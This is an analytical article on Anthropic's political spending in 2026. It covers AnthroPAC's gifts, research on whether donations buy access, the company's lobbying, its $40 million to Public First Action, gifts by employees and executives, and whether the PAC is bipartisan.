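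*Quid Pro Quo?* (Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, 2020) tested whether companies profit from their political contributions. It compared companies whose favored candidate had barely won with companies whose favored candidate had barely lost, in races for Congress, governor and state legislatures. Luck largely decides elections that close, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If having a favored candidate in office is worth money, share prices in the first group should rise relative to those in the second. A separate test followed US Senate campaigns and checked whether companies gained value as their candidates' chances improved. Neither test produced any evidence that companies benefited.

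An earlier study with a similar design, Pat Akey's *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (2015), did find a benefit. In close special elections to Congress, companies that had given to the winner earned abnormal stock returns about 3 percent higher than those that had given to the loser. But special elections are rare, and *Quid Pro Quo?* covers a much wider range of elections, so its null result is the safer guide to what a typical company gets.

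Access could still be useful despite that result. Close elections measure what a company gains when its candidate beats another company's. But a company that backed the loser can go to the winner's next fundraiser, and PACs that seek access often do. If both companies soon have access to the winner, their share prices need not diverge. Most of AnthroPAC's recipients were also in no danger of losing, so the value of a gift to Guthrie, for example, depends on what Guthrie's office does differently because of it.

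Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) came closest to answering that in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, the first randomized field experiment on the subject. An advocacy group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose whether each request described the attendees as donors or only as constituents. Offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5 percent of the time when told the attendees were donors, compared with 2.4 percent when told only that they were constituents. When other senior staff are included, policymakers made themselves available to donors three to four times as often.

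Because the wording was assigned at random, the difference must be due to the word "donor" and not to who the donors were or what they believed. But the experiment was small, and even at the higher rate, 191 offices would have granted fewer than two dozen top-level meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The visitors were also private citizens, who rarely get to see a member of Congress.

If AnthroPAC's gifts had the same effect on the 81 offices it supported, the number willing to offer a top-level meeting would rise from about two to about ten, at a cost of about $24,000 per extra meeting. This is only an illustration, and the true gain for Anthropic is probably smaller, because a leading AI company in a public fight with the Pentagon can get many of these meetings without contributing. Contributions may matter more for how soon a meeting happens, who attends and whether the office calls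 back.

A meeting is also useful to a donor only if it affects policy. Amy McKay, in *Buying Amendments?* (2020), suggested looking for effects in details that never come to a separate vote, and compared what interest groups had asked for in letters to the Senate Finance Committee with the amendments that senators proposed to the 2009 health care bill. Senators were more likely to propose what a group wanted if its lobbyists had given them money. The senators may have agreed with those groups all along, so the link is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it would explain how contributions could matter to companies without showing up in roll-call votes. Anthropic's lobbying report lists many places where such details could appear, above all the annual defense authorization bill, which has thousands of provisions.

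### The lobbyists behind the contributions

Access is useful mainly to a company with people in Washington who can use it, and Anthropic was hiring such people quickly. The quarterly figures for 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Anthropic's exact totals come from Legilist and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

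| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent $3.53 million in six months, more than the $3.13 million it reported for all of 2025. It also spent more in the second quarter than the chipmaker Nvidia, which reported $1.25 million.

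Industry spending on lobbying appears to have been even higher in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Anthropic's share can't be calculated from that total. The increase implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million, so POGO probably also counted fees reported by outside lobbying firms. Fourth-quarter reports are due in January 2027.

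AnthroPAC's contributions are small compared with these sums. Anthropic spent nearly 18 times as much on lobbying in half a year as AnthroPAC had given to all its candidates by mid-October. If the contributions made the company's lobbyists even slightly more effective, they would be good value, especially as the money came from employees.

The names of all seven lobbyists in the second-quarter *Lobbying Report* also appear on Transformer's list of AnthroPAC donors. Those donors gave $12,000 in total, about 3 percent of the itemized money. The share is small, but the people who ask congressional offices for meetings have also given their own money to the fund that supports those offices' campaigns.

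At least two recipients, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Derek Tran, once employed people who now lobby for Anthropic. Benjamin Merkel worked for Murray for 12 years before becoming a Senate liaison in the Biden White House. Justin Maturo was Tran's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. Both joined Anthropic's lobbying team in the first quarter of 2026. Murray's senior post on the Appropriations Committee is reason enough for a company PAC to support her. Tran, a first-term House member in a competitive seat, is a less obvious choice. Contributions to a lobbyist's former boss are common and legal, and they are best explained as a way to maintain a relationship.

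Anthropic has also built its outside lobbying around relationships. The Washington Examiner reported that since 2023 Anthropic had paid nearly $1 million to two firms founded by Republican lobbyists, Acquia Group and Continental Strategy, and about a quarter as much to Tower 19, which is aligned with Democrats. Anthropic later hired Avenue Solutions, which advertises three decades of ties to Democratic members and their staff. If Anthropic only wanted to make technical arguments about AI, it would have less need for firms that sell their connections to one party.

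Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, called this normal. Companies in every sector "want to have friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives", Beckel told Fortune (2026). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. With so many lobbyists competing for the same few people's time, even a small advantage could be worth paying for. But if every company's PAC gives to the same chairs, the contributions may only keep each company from falling behind.

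Anthropic's plans for 2028 openly combine money and access. Forlini reported that the person it was hiring in October to lead its political programs would run the company's political funding and also offer presidential candidates in both parties "AI policy education". Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, saw this as an early start on relationships with whoever enters the White House in 2029. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which studies corporate political spending, thought, less charitably, that the aim was to shape or stave off regulation. Staving off regulation fits badly with Anthropic's public support for it, but shaping it fits well, because a company that wants particular rules needs policymakers to listen as much as one that wants none.

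AnthroPAC can help with only part of this work. The decisions that hurt Anthropic most in 2026 came from the executive branch, where officials have no campaigns to fund. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to its models going offline and set off hurried negotiations, according to Axios. Anthropic's lobbyists reported contacts with the Commerce and Treasury departments that quarter. The quarter before, they had listed only Congress and the White House. Friendly members of Congress can question officials, hold hearings and rewrite procurement law, but they can seldom reverse such a decision quickly.

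## Anthropic's other political money

AnthroPAC handled less than 1 percent of the political money connected with Anthropic in 2026. Transformer counts $40 million from the company and $5.29 million from its employees, and only $360,074 of that went to AnthroPAC. The money had different owners, though headlines often call all of it Anthropic's. The $40 million belonged to Anthropic PBC, and its management decided how to use it. Employees funded AnthroPAC, but the committee chose the recipients. Employees gave the rest in their own names to recipients they chose themselves.

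The law treats these owners differently, but the distinction is less clear in politics. A senator who learns that Anthropic's chief executive has put $1 million into a super PAC will probably not care whether it was personal or company money.

### The company's $40 million

Both of Anthropic's large gifts went to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. The Washington Examiner reported that two former members of Congress, Utah Republican Chris Stewart and Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, founded it in November 2025. It works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which mostly passes money to other committees. Anthropic gave to the nonprofit, while Dario Amodei gave to the similarly named super PAC, Public First.

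Anthropic announced the first $20 million on February 12 and the second on July 21. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that the case for regulation had grown stronger as models improved. It cited its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

In the February announcement, Anthropic had put transparency first. By July it considered transparency alone insufficient and wanted governments to be able to verify developers' safety claims, fine companies that broke the rules, and slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

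In July, Anthropic also said that both gifts were only for Public First Action's public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government. It had not stated this condition in February.

Transformer had first reported the condition in April, in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. It had asked Anthropic whether the company's February gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, and a spokesperson replied that the company had restricted the gift "from being used to influence federal elections". Until then, most of the press had assumed there was no such restriction. A week after the gift, for example, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described a $450,000 effort by Public First Action's Democratic arm to help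 Alex Bores as the work of a committee backed by Anthropic. Transformer acknowledged that it had made the same assumption.

The restriction affects whether the gift was legal. If the contractor ban applies only to money meant for federal elections, a written restriction would put the gift outside the ban. The April statement mentioned only federal elections, the only ones the ban covers, while the July wording also includes state and local elections. The terms are not public, and Anthropic may have broadened the restriction between April and July or just described it more fully.

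### What does the restriction achieve?

Money is interchangeable, so a condition on one donor's gift does not limit what a group does with everyone else's. If Public First Action planned to spend $10 million from other donors on public education, it could use Anthropic's gift for that work instead and spend the $10 million on elections without breaking its promise to Anthropic. The condition reduces election spending only when the group has too little other money to cover the election spending it wants.

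Tax law bars a 501(c)(4) organization from making election work its primary activity, which is usually read to mean that election work must stay below half of the group's spending. Each additional dollar the group spends on education therefore lets it spend almost another dollar on elections, as long as another donor supplies it.

Carson told the *New York Times* in February that his group had raised nearly $50 million. Public First Action later declined to tell Transformer whether he meant the nonprofit or its super PACs. For illustration, suppose the nonprofit had $30 million from other donors, all unconditional, and spent everything it had.

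| Situation | Other donors' money | Anthropic's restricted money | Most it could spend on elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift from Anthropic | $30 million | None | Just under $15 million |
| After the February gift | $30 million | $20 million | Just under $25 million |
| After the July gift | $30 million | $40 million | $30 million |

In this example, the February gift raises the limit on election spending by $10 million, even though none of Anthropic's money pays for campaign advertisements. At that stage, the tax rule limits the group's election spending. Anthropic's condition matters only after the July gift, when half of the group's money is $35 million but only $30 million of the total is available for elections.

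The group seems to have spent far below that ceiling in the first half of the year. By mid-April its three super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million in spending, but FEC filings showed just one contribution to them from Public First Action, of $50,000. On June 30 the three had about $1.8 million in cash between them, according to the Washington Examiner. If the nonprofit had had tens of millions of dollars free for elections, the super PACs would probably have had more cash. The condition probably held the group back at this stage, unless it was saving its unrestricted money for the fall.

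By October, Public First Action had put another $3 million behind Scott Wiener's campaign for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat, according to a report by the political news outlet Punchbowl News that Zhou (2026) relayed in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*. If the group honored Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors. No public filing separates the nonprofit's money by donor, so outsiders have to take the group's word for it.

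The line between education and electioneering is also unclear. Public First Action ran advertisements telling viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Because such an advertisement does not tell anyone how to vote, it does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, though it could still help a congressman seeking reelection. Whether it would break Anthropic's condition depends on how the gift agreement defines influencing an election.

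Money that isn't spent on elections can still affect how politicians behave. Transformer argued that Public First Action had benefited from the belief that Anthropic was paying for its campaigns. The belief made the group look as strong as its much richer opponents, may have attracted other donors, and gave politicians some assurance that they could support regulation without losing their seats. But this advantage depended on a misunderstanding, and Anthropic gave the second $20 million after correcting it. Axios reported the condition along with the July gift. By then Anthropic must have thought the education and policy work was worth paying for in itself, or else valued the other money that its gift would free for elections.

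### Company gifts in California

Anthropic also reportedly gave about $900,000 to Democratic committees in California and a voter turnout group, which was disclosed only days before the election. That would be more than twice what AnthroPAC had raised by mid-October. California allows companies to contribute to party committees, and the federal contractor ban does not apply to state elections, so Anthropic could give this money openly for political use. Its July promise covered only the gifts to Public First Action.

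However, state and federal candidates appear on the same ballot, and a voter who turns out for one usually votes for the other too. It is unclear whether Anthropic gave anything comparable to California Republicans. FEC data would not show such a gift, because gifts to state committees appear in California's filings.

### Amodei's $1 million

Unlike the company's gifts, Amodei's personal gift to Public First could pay for election work. His earlier political gifts were much smaller. In 2020, while still at OpenAI, he gave $5,000 to a fund supporting Joe Biden.

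Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC on July 15, shows what the super PAC received and spent from April to June.

| Date in 2026 | Received | Passed to Jobs and Democracy PAC |
|---|---|---|
| May 4 | $1,000,000 from Amodei | |
| May 22 to June 3 | | $1,300,000 in three payments |
| June 8 to 11 | $2,149,900 from four other Anthropic employees; $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee | |
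| June 12 | | $2,000,000 |
| June 13 to 22 | $5,000 each from an OpenAI employee and an Anthropic employee | |

Public First began the quarter with $445,842. Before June 8, it received almost nothing besides Amodei's $1 million, so at least $850,000 of that gift must have gone into the first three payments to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Public First passed on the next round of gifts even faster. Four employees gave a total of more than $2 million within four days, including $999,900 from one of them, and Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC the day after the last gift.

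Jobs and Democracy PAC was supporting Bores in a Democratic primary in New York held on June 23. The dates suggest that the donors and the committee had this primary in mind, but a filing cannot prove intent, and Jobs and Democracy PAC could use the money in other races.

Six Anthropic employees, including Amodei, gave $3,154,900 of the $3,410,150 that Public First raised in the quarter, or 93 percent. The super PAC received nothing from Anthropic itself in that period, so calling it "Anthropic-backed" would misstate the legal source of its money, though it would give a fair idea of who was paying.

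Other employees also gave to super PACs. One researcher gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC formed to support Bores, whose first $50,000 had come from the same person. Jobs and Democracy PAC received $100,000 directly from one employee, and Defending Our Values PAC received $105,000 from two. Seven people gave about $4.15 million to these four super PACs, which is 84 percent of the employee money that Transformer lists outside AnthroPAC. Most "employee giving" at Anthropic therefore reflects the decisions of a few wealthy people.

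### Gifts to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel

Many more employees gave directly to campaigns, where the law limits an individual to giving a candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. The three candidates Anthropic's employees favored most, Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, together received $657,062.

| Candidate | Contributions | Total | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
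| Alex Bores, New York | 80 | $263,000 | $3,288 |
| Scott Wiener, California | 69 | $202,199 | $2,930 |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | 68 | $191,863 | $2,822 |

The averages are close to the $3,500 limit for one election, and the donors overlap heavily. At least seven employees gave the full $7,000 to each of the three, a total of $21,000 per person. That is more than four times what one person could give AnthroPAC in a year.

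By the end of March, Anthropic employees had already given $186,000 to Bores and more than $110,000 to Wiener, according to Transformer. The median employee who gave to campaigns had given $6,500 in total, and the three largest donors had given more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000. These figures cover more campaigns than Transformer's later tracker, so employees' total giving to campaigns is at least the $780,162 that the tracker lists for seven candidates.

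A dollar given to a campaign is generally more useful to the candidate than a dollar given to a super PAC. The campaign can spend it on staff, rallies or whatever message it thinks will work. A super PAC makes its own decisions, and the candidate may have to answer for its mistakes. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first and super PAC support second. But campaign contributions are limited, so even 80 of them to Bores came to about a third of what the researcher behind Dream NYC gave alone.

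Some employees also gave to state politicians. Beale (2026) noted in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that the state's legislature was considering new AI safety rules at the time. In California, a dozen employees gave about $470,000 to Xavier Becerra's campaign for governor shortly before the primary, according to a summary of Paviour's report, *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra in California primary's final weeks*. That averages about $39,000 each, or 11 times what a congressional candidate may accept from one person per election.

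### Did employees give on Anthropic's behalf?

Anthropic says its employees make political donations as private citizens and decide for themselves how to take part in politics. Skeptics can point out that the donations closely match the company's aims, since Anthropic supports state laws like those Bores and Wiener wrote. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, described Anthropic's workers and executives as "walking in lockstep".

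The same article contains the best evidence that Anthropic's employees weren't following orders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Bores, yet the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. They weren't giving to please their employer, and Anthropic's employees may well have given out of conviction too.

Transformer suggested where that conviction comes from. Many AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they will do the most good, and whose members often regard advanced AI as a grave risk. Members of the closely related online forum LessWrong had publicly urged one another to support particular candidates, including Bores and Wiener. Staff of several AI safety and effective altruist organizations also gave to the two candidates.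 People with these concerns are also more likely to want to work at Anthropic, so its employees and executives could make similar donations without anyone telling them to.

High pay also makes it easier for employees to give. Compensation at the leading AI companies often reaches the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes several million, and many employees have pledged to give much of it away. Anthropic's success therefore indirectly funds its employees' political giving, as any employer's does. This is legal as long as the company doesn't reimburse employees for their contributions, and nothing in the reports on these gifts suggests that Anthropic did.

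Political gifts from executives are harder to separate from the company's interests than gifts from engineers. Amodei speaks for Anthropic and negotiates with the government on its behalf, so politicians can reasonably read a gift from him as a sign of what the company wants. His gift was legally personal, but it supported committees whose aims closely resemble Anthropic's.

### Tom Brown's gifts to Republicans

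Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, according to Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. That one gift was larger than the total AnthroPAC had given to its 81 candidates by mid-October.

Brown also gave $5,300 to the gubernatorial campaign of Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had helped the Senate remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Other Anthropic executives and employees gave to her within one week in late June, when she faced a close primary. Shultz inferred that they had coordinated or attended a fundraiser.

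Brown's own gift arrived on September 7, a month after she had won the nomination, when she was very likely to become governor, so it could hardly have helped her win. Like many of AnthroPAC's gifts to safe incumbents, it makes more sense as a show of support or a way to build a relationship. Tennessee's next governor will also have a say over data centers, which Anthropic needs.

Texas state records list another $25,000 from a Thomas B. Brown at Anthropic to Project Red TX, a group that recruits Republicans for local offices. The form gives the donor's occupation as "engineer" rather than one of Brown's usual titles. The donor is probably the co-founder, because Shultz found no other Anthropic employee who matched the name, middle initial and San Francisco zip code.

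Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found three federal contributions that Brown made before these gifts, none of them to a Republican: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Democratic congressional candidate in Virginia in 2021, and $2,900 to another in Oregon in 2022. Brown's wife, an investor who does not appear in earlier federal records, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, while Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon. Brown has since been one of the company's main contacts with the White House.

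Shultz concluded that Brown had rebranded himself at a convenient moment for Anthropic. The timing fits that conclusion, but Brown's three earlier gifts, totaling $3,185 over six years, are weak evidence of his politics, and someone who has since become a billionaire may start giving seriously for the first time. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Brown and his wife had privately described themselves as allies of the Republican Party who wanted relationships in Washington. That description is consistent with both sincere support for the party and a convenient rebranding. The money was his own, and federal law did not limit how much he could give the super PAC.

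### The channels side by side

The amounts below are totals through different dates, mostly mid-October. The figures for personal gifts are minimums because no single database covers every federal and state campaign.

| Channel | Whose money | Amount | Who chose the recipient | What the law allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Anthropic's | $40 million | Anthropic chose the group, which decides how to spend the money within Anthropic's condition | Any amount, but a federal contractor may not fund federal election work |
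| California committees and turnout group | Anthropic's | About $900,000, reportedly | Anthropic | Company gifts under state rules; the contractor ban does not apply |
| AnthroPAC | Employees' | $403,937 raised | AnthroPAC | $5,000 per employee per year; $3,500 per candidate per election, or $5,000 after qualifying as a multicandidate committee |
| Public First and three other super PACs focused on AI | Amodei's and six other employees' | $4.15 million | Each donor chose a super PAC, which chose the races | Any amount |
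| Senate Leadership Fund | Tom Brown's | $250,000 | Brown chose the super PAC, which chose the races | Any amount |
| Campaigns for Congress | Employees' | At least $780,162 | Each donor | $3,500 per candidate per election |
| State candidates and groups | Brown's and other employees' | At least $560,000 | Each donor | Limits that vary by state |

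## Is AnthroPAC bipartisan?

A political committee can be bipartisan in its board, its recipients, its donors, or which candidates it helps win. The promises that The Hill, the Washington Examiner and Bloomberg Government reported in April covered only AnthroPAC's board and recipients. None mentioned a promise about amounts, close races or the donors' politics.

| Meaning of "bipartisan" | Promised in April? | Record to mid-October 2026 |
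|---|---|---|
| A board drawn from both parties | Yes | Not public |
| Gifts to candidates of both parties | Yes | 43 Republicans and 38 Democrats |
| Equal sums | No | 52% of the money for candidates went to Republicans |
| Equal help in close races | No | $9,750 to seven Democrats, $7,500 to three Republicans |
| Donors from both parties | No | Many also gave to Democratic campaigns; Transformer lists no employee gifts to Republican ones |

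AnthroPAC therefore kept the one promise that outsiders can check, and came close to equal sums without having promised them.

Giving both parties the same amount can still help one more than the other. If a committee gave $100,000 to Republicans in safe seats and $100,000 to Democrats in close races, only the Democrats would benefit on election day. AnthroPAC did not divide its money this way. Its gifts to candidates in close races were too small to matter. It also gave $15,000 to each of the four national party committees, two from each party, and those gifts were probably more useful because the committees concentrate their spending on close races.

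Anthropic could hardly have promised that the PAC's donors would come from both parties, because a company PAC relies on voluntary contributions. The donors' politics matter here mainly because critics used them to predict where the money would go.

### The doubts of April 3

Several allies of President Trump publicly doubted the promise on the day Anthropic registered the committee. They included David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025; Alex Bruesewitz, a political adviser to Trump; and Katie Miller, a podcast host who had worked in both Trump administrations. The Hill cited Anthropic's poor relations with the administration and past donations to Democrats as grounds for such doubts.

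Sacks had made a similar point six months earlier, in October 2025. Harbath recounts in the newsletter *Anchor Change* that Sacks called Anthropic a "Resistance organization" and suggested it was no coincidence that some of the largest Democratic donors in technology were close to it. Sacks named Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

The argument from past donations can be set out in four steps:

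1. People connected with Anthropic have given their political money to Democrats.
2. The same people fund AnthroPAC.
3. A committee gives to the politicians its funders prefer.
4. Therefore AnthroPAC will give to Democrats.

The argument from past giving depends on the claim, usually unstated, that a committee gives the way its funders do. That claim is doubtful for a company PAC, whose donors need not have any vote on the recipients. The argument also works only if "people connected with Anthropic" means the same people throughout, but the largest figures for past giving come mostly from people who do not fund AnthroPAC.

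### Who gave the $200 million?

According to one widely repeated claim, people connected with Anthropic have given more than $200 million to political causes, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats. Much of that money came from Moskovitz, an early investor in the company, and Hastings, a member of its board. Employees, counted separately in the same account, have given $998,000 since 2020, about 82 percent of it to Democrats.

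Employees' gifts equal about half a percent of the $200 million. About $180,000 of those gifts went to recipients other than Democrats. If 99.8 percent had gone to Democrats, that amount would have been only about $2,000.

An 82 percent share is still a strong lean, but it is a share of dollars, and a few large donors can dominate the total. It does not mean that 82 percent of Anthropic's donors, let alone its staff, are Democrats. Most of the $998,000 may be recent. Transformer counted more than $880,000 in gifts from Anthropic's employees by the end of March 2026, though the two counts may not cover the same gifts.

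The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, has applied the 99.8 percent figure to other groups of people. Its report *The $43 Billion Machine* uses the figure for more than $611 million in political giving by a network of wealthy effective altruists and by Anthropic's co-founders, board members, investors and employees. But one of the group's press releases describes it as the share of "founder, board, and employee political donations", without mentioning investors or the wider network. Moynihan (2026) repeated this narrower version in a November *New York Post* column, *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*.

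The arithmetic in the narrower version is nearly right, but it is misleading as a description of the staff. Hastings alone had given Democrats more than $20 million. Adding the employees' $998,000 and Dario Amodei's earlier gifts brings the total to about $21 million, of which roughly 99 percent went to Democrats. Because Hastings supplied about 94 percent of the total, the Democratic share would still be about 95 percent even if every employee had given only to Republicans.

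The report's title could also lead readers to confuse party politics with philanthropy. The $43 billion consists of $5.9 billion the donors have already given and $37.8 billion they have promised. The $611 million in political giving is about 1.4 percent of that total. Moynihan similarly predicted a windfall for the far left from the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. That pledge is to philanthropic causes, not to a party. American charities may not support candidates, though philanthropy can still affect politics by paying for research and advocacy.

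### The earlier count of $174 million

The Washington Examiner had published a similar claim before the $200 million one. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, approved Anthropic as an AI vendor. Soon afterward, the Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reported that the company's chief executive, board members and investors had given Democrats more than $174 million in recent elections.

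The table compares the counts.

| Count | Whose gifts | Total | Share to Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | Chief executive, board members and investors | More than $174 million | Covers only gifts to Democrats |
| The 99.8 percent claim | A group that includes investors and board members | More than $200 million | 99.8% |
| Bull Moose Project's report | Wealthy effective altruists and Anthropic's founders, board, investors and employees | More than $611 million | 99.8% |
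| Employees only, since 2020 | Anthropic's employees | $998,000 | About 82% |

Because the $174 million leaves out gifts to Republicans, it cannot show how one-sided the group's giving was. It also mixes people with very different ties to the company. The article gives amounts for only some of the donors:

| Donor | Tie to Anthropic | Gifts the article mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Early investor | $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024 |
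| Reed Hastings | Board member since May 2025 | More than $20 million to Democrats, including $7 million to a super PAC supporting Harris |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Invested $500 million in 2021 | $5.6 million in support of Joe Biden in 2020 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | More than $214,000 to Democratic candidates and committees |

These gifts total about $64 million. The article does not break down the remaining $110 million or so, part of which may have come from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whom the article describes as another early investor and longtime Democratic donor.

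Some donors gave before they had any tie to the company. Hastings gave the $20 million before joining the board. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported Biden in 2020, the year before Anthropic was founded. The article describes the $5.6 million as a gift to Biden's campaign, but the law then limited an individual's donations to a campaign to $2,800 per election, so nearly all of it must have gone to outside groups.

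Amodei's gifts, the only ones on the list from an Anthropic executive, make up about an eighth of 1 percent of the $174 million.

The legal limit makes the investors even less relevant to AnthroPAC. Moskovitz and Hastings could each have given it at most $5,000 a year, and their combined $10,000 would have been about 2.5 percent of what the committee had raised by mid-October. The Hill also reported that only employees would fund it. A critic's argument depends on very large, one-sided donations from the people who fund AnthroPAC. The investors made donations like that but hardly matter to its budget, while the employees who actually fund it gave much smaller and less one-sided amounts.

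### What Anthropic's leaders had said and given

The doubters had a better case about Anthropic's leaders, because the law lets a company control its PAC. Amodei's record before 2026 was clearly Democratic. He endorsed Harris before the 2024 election. In a Facebook post that he later deleted, he called Trump a "serious and legitimate threat to the rule of law" and compared him to a "feudal warlord". The recipients of his $214,000 in donations included Biden, Hillary Clinton and the Democratic National Committee, according to the Washington Examiner.

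The same article quotes a former Trump administration official who called Anthropic a "safe haven" for Biden officials opposed to Trump's AI policy. It names two: Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council and led Anthropic's national security policy, and Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic aide.

Like Amodei, other AI executives had supported Democrats. The Washington Examiner noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign effort and had once compared Trump to Hitler. But Altman publicly praised Trump after the president announced Stargate, an AI infrastructure venture involving OpenAI. Amodei's later disagreements with the administration set Anthropic apart more than his earlier donations did.

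Amodei answered the charge of partisanship in a statement on October 21, 2025, the day after Sacks's remarks. He said Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported his efforts to expand energy supply. Amodei had attended an energy summit in Pennsylvania with Trump, and other Anthropic executives had gone to White House events on health care and education. He added that every major AI company hires policy experts from both parties and that Anthropic had "hired Republicans and Democrats alike".

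These examples show that the company was willing to work with a Republican administration on issues where they agreed, but not that its leadership was politically balanced. Attending a White House event requires little of a company, and a company can hire from both parties while hiring many more people from one.

But a Democratic record is weak evidence that Anthropic's PAC would support only Democrats. A company that Republicans regard as hostile has more to gain from a relationship with them than one they already trust, so the facts that made Trump's allies skeptical also gave Anthropic a motive to support both parties. Amodei's February 27 memo suggests he was well aware that being seen as hostile hurt the company.

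### Testing the prediction

AnthroPAC gave Republican candidates $104,000 through mid-October, which contradicts the prediction. If it had split its money as employees had split theirs since 2020, Republicans would have received at most 18 percent, or about $36,000. At the 99.8 percent rate, the Republicans on the list would have received about $400 in total. After mid-October, AnthroPAC had too little money left to bring its giving close to either split.

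AnthroPAC also gave to Republicans at some risk to its own fundraising, if Li's findings about company PACs apply to its donors.

However, the committee knew that journalists and Trump's allies would check its first filings, and Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so even a company whose leaders strongly preferred Democrats would have had good reason to give to Republicans. The filings refute a prediction about where the money would go, but they are much weaker evidence about the political preferences of the people behind the committee.

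They also don't show that the gifts improved relations with Trump. Shultz notes that by early October Trump was saying he liked Amodei. But Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had reportedly been working to repair relations with the White House, and Amodei had just appeared there to sign a set of AI safety commitments. Either is a more likely cause than donations of a few thousand dollars to each of several dozen members of Congress.

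### Are the larger sums one-sided?

Political giving outside AnthroPAC raises a more serious doubt. A company that wanted to help Democrats while appearing neutral could keep its small, closely watched PAC balanced while larger sums went to Democrats by other routes. The 2026 totals partly fit this pattern. Anthropic itself reportedly gave about $900,000 to Democratic committees in California and a turnout group, and employees' personal gifts went heavily to Democrats.

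Transformer's figures suggest that employees' personal gifts favored Democrats by more than 13 to 1, or about $4.8 million to $355,000. Employees gave about $1.67 million to Democratic campaigns, Jobs and Democracy PAC and the super PAC supporting Alex Bores. They gave another $3.15 million to Public First, which passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC that spring. On the Republican side, two employees gave $105,000 to Defending Our Values PAC, and Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund. One employee's gift of $999,900 to Public First was almost ten times what AnthroPAC gave to all its Republican candidates.

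The ratio is approximate, because Transformer follows a limited set of recipients and misses some gifts to Republicans. It also overstates how much the donations helped Democrats defeat Republicans, since much of the money went to contests among Democrats. Donors gave to Bores to help him beat other Democrats in a Manhattan district that Republicans had almost no chance of winning. Scott Wiener was running in San Francisco, which is also heavily Democratic. Electing both would have given Congress two more advocates of AI regulation without changing the number of Democratic seats.

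Some donors cared more about AI policy than about party. One researcher gave $100,000 each to Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, the Democratic and Republican arms of the same network. That researcher also gave $400,000 to Public First and the legal maximum to several Democratic candidates, so even this donor's total leaned heavily Democratic.

These sums do not make AnthroPAC's own record less balanced, because employees chose the recipients of their personal gifts. The skeptics have a stronger case for doubting that Anthropic as a whole is bipartisan, because AnthroPAC's record covers less than 1 percent of the political money connected with the company. Using that record as evidence that the rest is bipartisan would repeat the skeptics' mistake of judging one group by how another spent its money.

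### Public First's work with Republicans

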